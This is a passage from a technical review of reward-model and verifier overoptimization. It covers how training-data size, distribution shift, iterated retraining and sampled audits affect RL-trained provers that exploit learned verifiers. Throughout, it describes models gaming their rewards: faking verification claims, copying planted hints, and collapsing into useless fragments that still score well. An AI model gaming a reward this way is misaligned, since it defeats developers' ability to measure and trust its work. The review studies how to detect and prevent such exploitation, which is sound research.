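A verifier trained on few or uniform examples may learn only coarse cues. For preference reward models, more training data let the prover reach a higher gold reward and reduced the overoptimization that followed. The gains shrank quickly as the dataset grew, and they came from new examples, since repeating old ones had almost no effect. The evidence for correctness verifiers is weaker because most of it comes from selecting among a handful of answers, which is too little optimization to show much exploitation.

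### Too little data to learn from

Gao and colleagues trained 12-million-parameter proxies on different numbers of comparisons and optimized the same prover against each. More data led to a higher gold reward and less overoptimization with both RL and best-of-n selection. The coefficients α and β changed less regularly with the amount of data than with the size of the proxy, so the team gave no formula for the effect.

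For best-of-n selection, they also tried every combination of proxy size and amount of data. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of all sizes barely did better than guessing, and selecting with them gained little gold reward. Above that, every proxy improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The larger proxies did not need substantially fewer comparisons to begin improving. But the team had seen the opposite in other internal experiments, and warns that this result may be a quirk of the set-up.

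A small dataset also means few training steps, because each proxy was normally trained on every comparison once. To find out whether the proxies lacked steps or examples, the team trained some for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons and others for one pass over 8,000. The table gives their losses on held-out comparisons. Guessing 50% on every comparison gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.6931.

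| Training data | Loss | Improvement on guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, read once | 0.6861 | 0.0070 |
| 2,000 comparisons, read four times | 0.6839 | 0.0093 |
| 8,000 comparisons, read once | 0.6549 | 0.0383 |

The extra passes left the gold reward unchanged, while the extra comparisons raised it substantially.

If proxies with equal validation loss were equally robust, a developer could make up for a small proxy with more data. But the team had only weak evidence that they are, even for preference models.

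### The square root of log M

Aouad and colleagues set out to find the missing formula. According to their law, the largest gain in gold reward that an optimizer can achieve grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest divergence from the original prover that the developer allows. The law comes from the idealized model described earlier, where σ is the standard deviation of the gold rewards and p is the fraction of answers relevant to any given prompt. One short argument limits the gain by K, and another limits it by M.

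The limit on K rests on a general inequality. If the optimized prover has a divergence of K from the original, the average of any quantity f under the optimized prover is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of eᶠ under the original. Let f be t times the distance of an answer's gold reward above the mean, for some positive t. The original prover chooses without regard to gold reward, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Therefore

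t · gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t gives the inequality behind the earlier ceiling of σ√(2K).

For the limit on M, let Z be the lead over the mean of the best relevant answer among those compared, whose number is on average at most 2pM. The comparisons carry no information about other answers, so the gain can't exceed the average of Z. The average of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2), because the largest of several positive numbers is never more than their sum. Taking logarithms gives

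t · gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM) + t²σ²/2

This is the earlier inequality with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so in this model a dataset of M comparisons caps the gain at the same level as a KL budget of that many nats.

The team also constructs a case that comes close to the cap. It uses the M comparisons on every pair among √(2M) answers, which ranks them completely, and then favours the highest-ranked relevant answers. The logarithm of √M is half that of M, so for large K and M the gain falls short of the cap by a factor of at most about √2.

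They advise letting K grow in step with log(pM), because a smaller K leaves gains unused and a larger one risks overoptimization. For best-of-n selection with large n, K is about log n − 1, so setting K to log(pM) means choosing n of about e·p·M. A developer who doubles the data can therefore double n.

The benefit of collecting more data is small. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) rises from 2.53 to 3.55, so 500 times as much data multiplies it by only 1.4. Another factor of 1.4 would take about 60 billion comparisons. The cap rises faster if p is small, because log(1 + 2pM) then starts from a lower value. With p at one in a thousand, the cap rises by a factor of about 2.8 over the same range.

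### How well the law fits

Aouad's team tested the law with the 70-billion-parameter gold model and the three proxy sizes mentioned earlier. A 4-billion-parameter prover wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labeled 300 pairs per prompt. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n selection reached, then fitted the formula a + b√(log M) to these peaks.

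When the labels contained no noise, √(log M) fit the peaks closely for every proxy size, with an R² (the share of the variation in the peaks that a formula explains) between 0.97 and 0.99. For the smallest proxy, R² was 0.992 for √(log M), 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. The difference between log M and √(log M) was statistically significant only for the two larger proxies.

The team then added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels, and R² fell only to between 0.947 and 0.963. This noise was most likely to flip the gold model's preference when two answers had nearly equal scores. Mistakes in a verifier's training data can be more harmful. An answer key always accepts a right number reached by bad reasoning, so more labels from the same key repeat the error instead of averaging it out.

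The formula deserves less trust than these figures suggest. The constant a is free, so the fit doesn't show that the gain itself grows by a factor of 1.4. Each proxy was also trained on its data only once, in batches of 600 comparisons, so the one with the least data received one update and the one with the most received 500. More data therefore also meant more training, two effects that Gao's team separated by repeating the same comparisons.

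The fit also does little to explain why the formula works. All the test prompts and their answers were new, so the whole gain came from the proxies' generalization, which the model represents only through p. The fits concern the height of the peak, not the n at which it occurs, so they don't directly test the advice about K.

### Why scarce data need not cause a fall

The proxy in the theory is a Bayesian estimate that scores each answer by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Aouad and colleagues show in an appendix that the proxy–gold gap of the chosen answers is therefore zero on average, however the optimizer uses the comparisons to choose them. A larger K can't lower the gold reward, because an optimizer with a larger budget could still make the same choices. Once the optimizer has used all the information in the data, the gold reward levels off.

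Scarce data alone therefore makes answer quality plateau. A verifier of this kind trained on few examples would give most answers similar, cautious scores, so selecting with it would help little but do no harm. Quality falls only if the verifier is confidently wrong about answers its training data do not cover, as in extremal Goodhart. More data helps if it covers some of those answers.

Suppose a verifier learns to reject every kind of wrong answer that appears in its M training examples and overrates every kind that doesn't. A kind that makes up a fraction b of the prover's answers is missing from the data with probability of about e^(−bM), so any kind more common than 3/M has at least a 95% chance of being included. The missing kinds are mostly rarer than that, and best-of-n selection is unlikely to encounter a particular one until n is around M/3. Ten times more data would delay this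 until n is ten times larger, the same proportionality that follows from Aouad's advice about K.

More training data would delay exploitation much less under RL. In the earlier calculation, each round trained the prover to copy the output of best-of-8, so an exploit's share could grow eightfold per round. An exploit that is ten times rarer would then need only about one extra round to reach the same share, provided that the prover writes it at all.

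### Labels for right and wrong

Aouad's experiments used preferences and trained no prover. For correctness labels there is a separate theory, by Somerstep, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*. They study a prover that writes strings of bits, and a verifier that learns from labels marking each string as correct or incorrect. For this case, their limit on the failure rate of best-of-n selection is essentially

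failure rate ≤ 2nε + (1 − α)ⁿ

Here ε is the share of the prover's answers that the verifier misjudges, and α is the smallest share of correct answers on any problem. The term (1 − α)ⁿ covers the cases with no correct answer among the samples and shrinks as n grows. The term 2nε grows with n because each additional sample is another answer that the verifier may misjudge. The table shows the n that minimizes the sum when α is 30%.

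| Answers misjudged (ε) | Best n | Limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 22% |
| 0.1% | 15 | 3.5% |
| 0.01% | 21 | 0.5% |

If some verifier of the kind being trained can judge every answer correctly, ε shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/M, where M is now the number of labeled answers. The n in their guarantee then grows only with log M, whereas in Aouad's model it grows with M itself. In the preference model a longer search can always find a better answer, but here one correct answer is enough, and further samples only add risk. The guarantee assumes the worst possible placement of the verifier's errors, so a much larger n may be safe with a real verifier.

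If no verifier of that kind is perfect, ε can't fall below the error of the best one, no matter how many labels the developer collects. Getting below that error requires a different kind of verifier, perhaps a larger one.

The theory also assumes that every label comes from an independently drawn problem. Cobbe and colleagues instead labeled 100 solutions to each problem, a case that Somerstep and colleagues leave open. Those 100 solutions share one right answer, which a verifier can memorize. Cobbe and colleagues found that verification didn't help when the training set contained few problems, and they attribute this to verifiers memorizing answers faster than they learn what correct reasoning looks like. With enough problems, verification helped a lot, and it improved more with additional data than ordinary fine-tuning did.

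Verifiers with 175 billion parameters needed fewer training problems to overtake the fine-tuned models than verifiers with 6 billion did. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Gao's finding that larger proxies don't start learning with less data, because the experiments measured different things. Cobbe's team made the prover and the verifier the same size, so the larger verifier also judged a better prover's solutions. They ran the 175-billion-parameter experiment only once. Gao's team kept the prover fixed and measured how much data a proxy needed to do better than guessing.

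Changes to the training method can also make up for some missing data. Cobbe's verifiers soon overfitted when they scored only the complete solution, but those that scored the solution after every token were still improving late in training. Dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training, made the solution-level verifiers perform about as well as the token-level ones.

A more recent verifier needed far fewer problems. *HSRM* (2026) trained verifiers that use a language model's hidden states, its internal representations of the text, to choose among eight answers from a 1.7-billion-parameter prover. Even with small training sets, the chosen answers were more accurate than a single answer. Going from 25 to 500 training problems raised accuracy on GSM8K from 83.4% to 86.2%, and raised the chance that the verifier scored a correct answer above a wrong one to the same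 problem from 0.61 to 0.72. On harder problems from MATH, going from 10 to 125 training problems raised accuracy from 75.5% to 77.8%. Choosing among only eight answers puts little optimization pressure on the verifier, though, so these gains show that it ranked ordinary answers better but don't show that exploitation would begin later.

### An agent trained against a process verifier

A direct test requires training a prover against verifiers that have seen different amounts of data. Choudhury (2025) tried this in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* with a 3-billion-parameter agent that plays ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The agent receives a goal, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet, and has 30 turns to reach it by typing commands.

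The process verifier, also a 3-billion-parameter model, estimates after each command how likely the agent is to eventually succeed. It is trained on rollouts, which are complete attempts at a game by the current agent. The label for a command in a given situation is the average result of all rollouts that included that command in that situation. During RL, the verifier ranks alternative commands, and the update makes the higher-ranked one more likely while a penalty keeps the agent close to its previous version. Choudhury repeated the procedure three times with fresh rollouts, and the agent's success rate on unfamiliar games rose from 64.9% to 88.1%.

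Choudhury attributes exploitation to an agent drifting too far from the verifier's training data or to a verifier trained on too few rollouts. To test the effect of data quantity, the study used verifiers trained on 10,000 and 70,000 rollouts. With a 10,000-rollout verifier, the agent's success rate peaked at 82%, began to fall after 400 training steps, and ended at 70%, while the verifier's reward on validation data rose throughout. Scores from several verifiers trained on different parts of the data all rose too, so they did not reveal the exploitation.

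Choudhury shows curves for verifiers trained on 70,000 rollouts, but uses them to compare two training methods, which worked about equally well. In discussing these runs, Choudhury doesn't mention a fall in success or give success rates at matching steps. Choudhury also writes that the agent collected 10,000 rollouts per round in the main experiment, but attributes the same success rates to 70,000 in a later table. The study therefore documents overoptimization of a verifier trained on 10,000 rollouts, but not how much longer one trained on 70,000 would have lasted.

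Another experiment in the same study offers indirect support. In a run with 10,000 rollouts, the success rate dropped from 64% to 32% before recovering. Choudhury attributes the drop to noise in the verifier. Choudhury then blended the verifier's training labels with estimates of how much each command would help another, moderately successful agent. These estimates came from 70,000 of that agent's rollouts. With the blended labels, the success rate rose steadily for 700 steps to 82%, compared with 65% for the agent that supplied the estimates. The additional rollouts probably helped, but they also brought in information from a different agent, so the improvement can't be attributed to the amount of data alone.

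### More examples or more varied ones?

The amount of training data and its variety often grow together. Aouad's team, for example, added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. Studies of verifiers for coding agents have varied the source of the examples, which separates amount from variety somewhat better.

In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024), an outcome verifier chose among an agent's attempts to solve programming problems. When the verifier was trained on a mix of the agent's own attempts and attempts by other models, the system solved 27% of the problems with eight attempts per problem. When it was trained only on attempts by Claude and GPT models, the success rate stopped improving at around 22%. Training only on the agent's own attempts gave moderate gains.

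*SWE-RM* (2025) describes a similar pattern for verifiers that judge code without running it. Mixing the agent's own attempts with attempts by Claude Sonnet 4 gave the best overall balance of ranking and calibration (how closely a verifier's stated probabilities match actual success rates), though the agent's own attempts alone did better on some measures. Variety in the problems also had mixed effects. Problems from SWE-rebench gave the best ranking of any single source, while adding problems from two other collections improved calibration and made further data more useful.

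Evidence from other fields supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. *ProofVerifier* (2026) built training data for judging mathematical proofs by varying three aspects of how the examples were produced. Removing the variation in any one aspect lowered the verifier's accuracy from 76.8%, but it also left less data. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) trained a process verifier for data-analysis agents and tested three ways of filtering out doubtful examples. One filter helped slightly when the verifier chose among four solutions, but aggressive filtering gave no consistent improvement. The paper suggests that the cleaner data lost too much variety, but filtering also left fewer examples, which may explain part of the result.

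None of these four studies shows that varied data postpones exploitation under RL, but the blind-spot calculation gives a reason to expect that the right kind of variety would. If a kind of wrong answer makes up one in a billion of the prover's outputs, it takes about three billion random samples to have a 95% chance of including it in the training data. For Huang's fine-tuned verifier, even ten times as many answers from the same strong model would probably not have included an opening brace. A developer who knows about an exploit can write a few examples by hand, but handwritten examples cover only the exploits that someone has already thought of.

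## What happens when the prover leaves the verifier's training distribution?

Developers collect a verifier's training data before they optimize a prover against it, so the data reflect the answers the prover wrote before optimization. Optimization changes those answers and makes answers that the verifier overrates more common. The prover therefore moves towards the answers on which the verifier is most often wrong. Developers don't know how often it is wrong on these answers, because they know its error rate only for answers like the ones they have checked.

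### An accuracy figure belongs to a mixture of answers

A verifier's accuracy on a test set is an average, and it can vary widely between kinds of answers even when nobody optimizes against the verifier. For *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had experts label one reasoning model's answers to about 4,000 mathematics and science questions. They used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, as a verifier that saw each full response and the reference answer and gave a short verdict. It judged 91% of the physics answers correctly but only 55% of the biology answers.

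A verifier's errors can also depend on problem difficulty. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier without reference answers that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If a prover learns to solve harder problems, such a verifier will reject more of its correct answers. The review also cites a process verifier that became less accurate as RL went on.

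Optimization changes the mixture in a particular direction. Let an answer's error be the verifier's score minus the answer's actual correctness. Under the exponential reweighting described earlier, the average error changes with the strength β at the rate

d(average error)/dβ = Cov(error, score)

This covariance is zero if the verifier's scores match the real success rates at every score level, and positive if the highest-scoring answers are the most overrated.

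In an invented example, half of a prover's ordinary answers are correct, and the verifier judges 95% of them correctly, with equal numbers of false acceptances and false rejections. At first, one answer in 1,000 is of another type, which is always wrong but which the verifier always accepts. The table shows what happens as training makes this type more common.

| Share of the rare type | Verifier's accuracy | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
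|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94.9% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 85.5% | 55% | 45% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 75% | 25% |

The verifier is the same in every row, but on the last mixture it does worse than chance. The original test would have given little warning of this, because in 1,000 of the original prover's answers the verifier would make about 51 mistakes, only one of them on the rare type.

### How a useful cue stops working

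When the prover's answers move outside the range of the verifier's training data, the verifier has to extrapolate, which is the extremal Goodhart effect described earlier. But the verifier can also fail on answers similar to its training data, if a cue that used to indicate correctness no longer does.

Suppose that in the training data, 60% of correct solutions and 15% of wrong ones end with the claim that the answer fits when substituted back into the problem. If half of all solutions are correct, a solution with this claim is correct 0.60/(0.60 + 0.15) = 80% of the time, and the verifier learns to score it at about 0.80. RL then teaches the prover to add the claim to every solution without doing the substitution. Half the solutions are still correct, but the verifier now scores all of them at about 0.80.

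Retraining the verifier on the new solutions corrects this error, because the sentence now appears in both correct and incorrect solutions. The verifier then has to rely on other cues, which the prover can learn to imitate. The new data cover what the current prover writes, but the next prover will write something else, partly because the retrained verifier rewards different things.

Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, measured this kind of decay in image generation. Their generator, Scale-RAE, includes a language model that can judge whether an image matches its prompt, and they used this judgment as the reward for RL. As an independent standard, they averaged the scores of three other models that predict which images people prefer. They froze the verifier at its original weights and tracked how well its ranking of new images agreed with the ranking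 from this average. The rank correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as d, the square root of the KL divergence, grew.

In all five training runs against the frozen verifier, the verifier's score rose and the panel's score fell. Performance on GenEval, a separate benchmark of how well images match their prompts, dropped by 7.6 points. The images were still coherent, but they did not match their prompts. In one, a cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer, and in another a white truck had become a van. By a measure based on the original generator's probabilities, the images remained within the range that covers 95% of that generator's samples.

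So the prover's output distribution can shift far without producing any answer that was improbable under the original prover, because the proportions of different answers change. A filter that rejects unusual answers would have missed these images. This evidence is limited because the panel also consists of learned models, which may consistently miss some errors.

The frozen verifier never changed, so its declining agreement came entirely from the new images. In matched runs where the verifier shared its trainable weights with the generator, RL also damaged the verifier, and its AUC on a fixed set of good and bad images fell from 0.812 to 0.630.

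### What several rounds of retraining should gain

The usual response to drift is to label some of the prover's new answers and train a new verifier. Gao and colleagues worked out what their RL law implies if developers do this repeatedly. Suppose optimization covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new proxy. One round gains (d/k)·(α − β log(d/k)), and k such gains add up to

gold = d(α − β log d + β log k)

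Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the gold reward. With the invented coefficients from earlier, α = 1 and β = 0.5, and a distance of 2.7, the gold reward is 1.36 after one round, 2.30 if the same distance is split into two rounds, and 3.24 if it is split into four.

The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be summed. The team based the second assumption on their RL runs, in which d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

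Retraining improves only the β term. The α terms of the k rounds add up to αd for any k. In the team's interpretation, α already includes the loss to noise. A new proxy has new chance errors, and if they are as large as before, the same fraction of each gain is lost. But this conclusion depends partly on assuming that α is constant. If the additional data made each new proxy more accurate, α could rise too.

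The formula can't hold for every k, because at a fixed total distance it predicts unlimited gain as the rounds get shorter. This prediction comes from the RL law's unrealistic slope near zero. Gao and colleagues expect the law to fail below some minimum distance, and they left experiments with several rounds to future work.

### What several rounds of retraining did gain

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran such an experiment with preference reward models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. The prover had 410 million parameters, the proxies mostly had 70 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the latest prover wrote new pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labeled them, and the team trained a new proxy and optimized the prover against it.

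Retraining reduced overoptimization but did not end it. After one round, the gold reward fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, while provers trained with later proxies stayed above their starting levels. The gap between proxy and gold rewards narrowed each round, but by less after the third.

The team also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores as the prover changed. The mismatch was small while the prover's responses resembled the proxy's training data. At higher KL divergence it grew again in every round, fastest in the first. Each new proxy was therefore reliable for a while, then failed in the same way as the previous one.

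Training each proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far gave the best results, but it also provided later proxies with up to four times as much data as in the first round. When the team kept the amount of data constant, training on a sample from all rounds did slightly better than training on only the newest comparisons, which suggests that covering the earlier responses helps even without more data.

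The most robust method restarted each round of optimization from the original prover. When the team instead continued from the latest prover, with proxies trained on samples from all rounds, the prover overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth.

Gao's formula describes the second arrangement, because it adds up the distances from successive rounds. The result is consistent with the formula, since these provers trained for 6,000 steps per round and evidently went past the peak. It shows that the gains the formula predicts depend on stopping each round before it passes the peak.

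A made-up example suggests why restarting from the original prover each round helps. Suppose one round of RL can make an exploit at most 1,000 times as common. With restarts, an exploit that begins at one in a billion can never exceed one in a million, so retraining only has to deal with the more common ones. If each round continues from the last, two rounds can multiply the exploit's share by a million and three by a billion, so the verifier has to cover ever rarer kinds of answers. The drawback of restarting is that the prover also loses the real improvements from earlier rounds and has to relearn them.

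### Retraining on checked answers

Drift can make old labels uninformative, but new labels help only if they are correct. Reddy M and Karmakar tested retraining with labels from running the programs, using the 60 small program tasks and the linear verifier described earlier. In each of ten rounds, they sampled 512 programs, ran the 32 that the verifier scored highest, and refitted the verifier with those results added to its data. They kept a frozen copy of the verifier for comparison.

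The gold reward of the frozen verifier's top choice fell slightly, from 0.154 to 0.125, while that of the refitted verifier's top choice rose from 0.154 to 0.306. The average difference between score and gold reward on the chosen programs stayed at about 0.10 for the frozen verifier and fell from 0.101 to 0.075 for the refitted one.

This very small experiment used toy tasks and had no prover that learned. Selection alone produced the exploitation, so the experiment shows that checking the answers a verifier favours helps, but it doesn't test whether refitting can keep up with a changing prover.

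The larger version of the task gave the same result. After 12 rounds, the linear verifier's choices scored 0.312 with refitting and 0.180 without. The stronger, tree-based verifier's choices scored 0.358 and 0.272. In a related test, the verifier improved more from 300 labels on programs it had picked than from 3,000 labels on random programs.

The advantage of labelling the verifier's own picks disappeared when one verifier had to judge real Python code across many problems. Labels on 720 random programs worked at least as well as labels on 720 of its picks. Reddy M and Karmakar ruled out two other explanations and suggest, but have not tested, that labels on the picks may correct the verifier's scores for similar programs while making its ranking of other programs worse.

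They also trained a prover, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to write short Python programs through 400 steps of RL with a KL divergence penalty, under four rewards. The frozen verifier was a linear formula fitted to 1,600 programs from the original prover. The refitted verifiers started out identical, and the researchers updated them every 25 steps with labels for 10% of the recent programs. The table shows averages over the last 25 steps. The gold reward is the result of running the programs.

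| Reward during training | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen verifier | 0.615 | 0.063 |
| Verifier refitted on a language model's judgments | 0.530 | 0.288 |
| Verifier refitted on results of running programs | 0.528 | 0.397 |
| Running every program | 0.460 | 0.460 |

The run with the frozen verifier peaked at a gold reward of 0.617 and ended with a prover that wrote useless fragments of about 17 tokens. The prover's KL divergence was only 1.35 nats, about the same as for choosing the best of ten answers. A prover can therefore leave the region where a verifier works by moving only a little in certain directions. With a verifier refitted on real results, the divergence was only 0.096 nats.

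The experiment used one run per reward and a deliberately weak verifier. All four runs ended below their peaks, including the one that rewarded real results, which fell from 0.687 to 0.460. Some of the decline therefore has causes other than exploitation, but those causes can't account for the frozen-verifier run's fall to 0.063.

The language model's judgments helped less because they were off by 0.32 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Chen and Pan also tried an even weaker source of labels, the image verifier itself. They had it label the new images five times, with 2,000 steps of training after each update. Every update improved the verifier's agreement with the panel for a while, but peak agreement per round fell from 0.50 to 0.19. A verifier that labels its own training data can't learn about its blind spots, because it labels the wrong answers there as right.

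Robot learning has the same problem. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) survey about 150 verifiers for robots and note that a learned verifier is a worse substitute for a person's judgment the further its training data are from the cases it later judges. Some of the methods they describe collect labels in the states the learner actually reaches. In one driving system, a person takes over when the car enters an unsafe state, and the correction becomes a training example for that state.

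### When a better prover makes for a misleading test

*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) describes a common situation in which testing a verifier on the current prover's answers, as drift seems to call for, gives misleading results. This happens when success has several requirements and the verifier judges only one of them.

Take mathematics answers that have to be right and also have to appear in a box. One verifier judges the format alone, and a developer audits it against overall success. The audit uses AUC, here the chance of scoring a successful answer above a failed one. Let q be the share of failed answers that are nevertheless boxed. Then

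AUC = (1 − q)·A_own + q·A_cross

Here A_own is the chance that the verifier scores a successful answer above an unboxed one, and A_cross is the chance that it scores a successful answer above a boxed one with the wrong number. A perfect format checker has A_own = 1 but A_cross = 1/2, because it cannot distinguish two boxed answers. Its AUC is therefore 1 − q/2, which falls towards 1/2 as the prover learns to box its answers.

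Cieślak and Łubiński observed this on GSM8K before and after training a prover on pairs of better and worse answers.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are boxed and right | 30% | 65% |
| Failed answers that are boxed (q) | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| AUC of the learned format verifier | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| AUC of a perfect format checker | 0.92 | 0.52 |

The learned verifier still scored successful answers above unboxed ones more than 99% of the time, although this audit made it look useless. The prover had stopped leaving answers unboxed, which was the mistake the verifier was meant to catch, so nearly all the remaining failures were ones it was not designed to detect.

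Such an audit can also prefer the worse of two verifiers. Suppose verifier f has the higher A_own, by a margin Δ_own, and verifier g has the higher A_cross, by a margin Δ_cross. The audit ranks g first when

q > Δ_own / (Δ_own + Δ_cross)

In a test with engine designs that had to be physically feasible and meet a mass requirement, this threshold was 0.64 and q had reached 0.97. In the audit, an imperfect feasibility verifier had an AUC of 0.532 and a perfect one had an AUC of 0.515.

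A developer who sees the AUC fall might retrain the verifier on the prover's new answers, but this can make the verifier worse. Cieślak and Łubiński tried it with language models that propose programs for processing heart recordings. Small verifiers, either neural networks or decision trees, judged whether each program stayed within limits on running time and memory. They retrained these verifiers on programs that the provers wrote after training. The table gives each verifier's AUC for detecting violations among the original provers' programs.

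| Retraining data | Llama, neural network | Llama, trees | Phi, neural network | Phi, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| New programs, labeled by overall success | 0.883 | 0.567 | 0.908 | 0.519 |
| New programs, labeled by the limits alone | 0.999 | 0.765 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| The same, plus old programs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Training on labels for overall success did the most harm, because the verifier learned to predict something other than its own requirement. Even correct labels damaged one of the four verifiers. After training, the provers rarely broke the limits, and the usable test sets from the Llama runs that the researchers could evaluate contained no violations. A verifier could therefore learn almost nothing about recognising violations from the new data.

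The damage also affected later decisions. The share of chosen programs that broke the limits rose by 1.1 to 5.5 percentage points when best-of-16 selection used the verifiers retrained on overall success to filter candidates.

Adding old programs to the retraining data prevented the damage. For audits, the researchers advise testing a verifier on answers that fail its own requirement. These become harder to find as the prover improves. To collect 100 unboxed answers, a developer would have to look through about 120 failed answers at q = 0.16 and 2,500 at q = 0.96. Keeping a stock of old failures takes less work, but it can't reveal new blind spots.

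The evidence for harmful retraining comes from one benchmark with small verifiers and a requirement that a program can check exactly. The researchers did not retrain a verifier the size of a language model or train a prover against a retrained one. Their argument also assumes that developers audit a verifier that checks one requirement by comparing its scores with overall success. Developers can avoid the misleading AUC by labelling that requirement directly, but this doesn't restore the missing failures.

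A verifier that judges whole answers has no separate requirement of this kind, so the formula for AUC does not carry over directly. A shortage of old mistakes can still affect it. Once a prover stops leaving solutions unfinished, a verifier retrained only on its new answers may stop rejecting unfinished ones. This may be partly why Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping every earlier comparison, much as Kirchner's team kept solutions from all its earlier provers.

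## How can exploitation be noticed without a gold reward?

Researchers noticed almost every case of exploitation described so far because they could check the answers. Such checks are usually missing or hard to obtain where developers most need a learned verifier, so a rising score could mean that the prover is improving or that it has found a flaw in the verifier. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites evidence of a "reliability cliff", a sharp drop in the reward's agreement with the truth once no program can check the reward.

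Developers need some information about correctness from outside the training run to tell whether a model is exploiting its verifier, because the verifier's scores alone can't settle this. Each practical way of getting that information misses different exploits.

### What the training record leaves open

Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier is fixed and never rejects a correct answer, and that training follows the exact gradient of the acceptance rate, so the acceptance rate never falls. By their condition, given earlier, correctness falls exactly when the loss from a growing share of wrong answers among those accepted outweighs the gain from higher acceptance. A developer can read the acceptance rate from the training log, but not the share of wrong answers, because the log doesn't record which accepted answers are wrong.

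Analyzing the training log cannot reveal whether a verifier is being exploited if training uses only the verifier's verdicts. Suppose two runs have the same prompts, verifier and random numbers, but every accepted answer is correct in run A and some are wrong in run B. Both runs produce the same first answers, the same first update and, from there, identical records. Any alarm computed from the record therefore goes off in both runs or in neither. An alarm that catches 80% of runs with exploitation also goes off in 80% of the matching runs without it.

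The record here includes the prompts, answers, verdicts, probabilities and gradients, and anything computed from them, such as KL divergence, answer length and repetition.

A developer who knows that some exploitation is occurring still can't tell which answers are wrong. For any accepted answer, the record is consistent with a case where that answer is correct and a case where it is wrong, with exploitation present in both. Any method the developer uses to guess has an error rate of at least one half in one of the two cases.

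The developer also can't safely use the record to correct the training. If the correct answers were wrong and the wrongly accepted ones were correct, the record would be the same, but an update that suppressed the wrong answers would now suppress the correct ones. For the same reason, no penalty that uses only the prover and the verifier is guaranteed to work.

These results concern guarantees that must hold no matter which accepted answers are correct. Developers usually know something about the task that rules out some of the possibilities. Anyone who reads "Happy Birthday." in reply to a mathematics problem can tell without the verifier that it is wrong, so reading a few answers is enough to notice the crudest exploits. The proof matters most for wrong answers that look right.

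### Checking a sample of answers

The most direct method is an audit, in which a person or a trusted procedure checks some of the accepted answers. Multiplying the acceptance rate by the share of audited answers that are correct gives an estimate of the success rate.

In the earlier example, acceptance rises from 50% to 80% while the wrong share grows from 10% to 50%, so correctness falls from 45% to 40%. With 100 random audits at each point, the estimates of the wrong share have standard errors of 3 and 5 points, so the developer can easily detect the increase. The fall in correctness is much harder to establish, because the estimates of correctness have standard errors of 1.5 and 4 points. The developer needs about 300 audits at each point before the five-point fall is twice its standard error. These numbers don't depend on how many answers the prover writes in total.

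Moya and colleagues also use audits to steer training. Let g be the direction in which a change of weights raises the acceptance rate fastest, and let h be the same for the probability of the wrong answers that audits have found. Subtracting a multiple of h from the update makes those answers rarer, but it can make correct answers rarer too, because all answers share the same weights. So they first remove the part of h that points along g:

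h⊥ = h − (g·h / ‖g‖²)·g

Projected audit correction then moves the prover in the direction g − λh⊥, where λ sets the strength of the correction. Because h⊥ is at right angles to g, the acceptance rate initially grows as fast as it would without the correction, so any probability the correction takes from wrongly accepted answers goes to correct ones. Wrongly accepted answers become rarer if λ‖h⊥‖² is greater than g·h.

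The prover in the earlier example starts with a 10% probability of giving the correct answer, 20% of giving a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and 70% of giving an answer that it rejects. Without a correction, 73% of the initial growth in acceptance goes to the accepted wrong answer. With the correction and λ at about 6, all of it goes to the correct answer.

The guarantee requires audits that cover every wrong answer the prover gives, a correction that stays strong enough as the prover changes, and a verifier that accepts all correct answers. If the verifier rejects some correct answers, the prover may stop writing them because they earn no reward, so total correctness can fall even while wrongly accepted answers become rarer.

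Moya's team tested the correction on the digit-replacement task, where ordinary RL had left only 2.2% of answers correct. The prover started at 30.5% and reached 97.2% with audits of every accepted answer, or 95.2% with audits of a random quarter, about 72 labels per run. Subtracting h without removing the part along g eventually worked equally well (98.4% and 96.1%), but it took longer. After five rounds with full audits, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 65.6% with this method, compared with 85.0% when the part along g was removed.

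The task was favourable because the main exploit was copying a planted hint, so a few labels could represent most of the wrong answers. In a simulated task with a small neural network, wrongly accepted answers remained common when the audits covered only a small, fixed part of those answers. A developer who faces many unrelated exploits would probably need many more labels.

### Testing the verifier before training

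Developers can also look for false acceptances before training begins. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* describes doing this with fuzzing, which means feeding a program many odd inputs. A generator writes answers that are wrong by construction, for example by adding a contradictory final answer, so nobody has to judge them. A deliberately faulty arithmetic checker accepted 83% of these answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 23%, and comparing numbers more strictly reduced it to zero.

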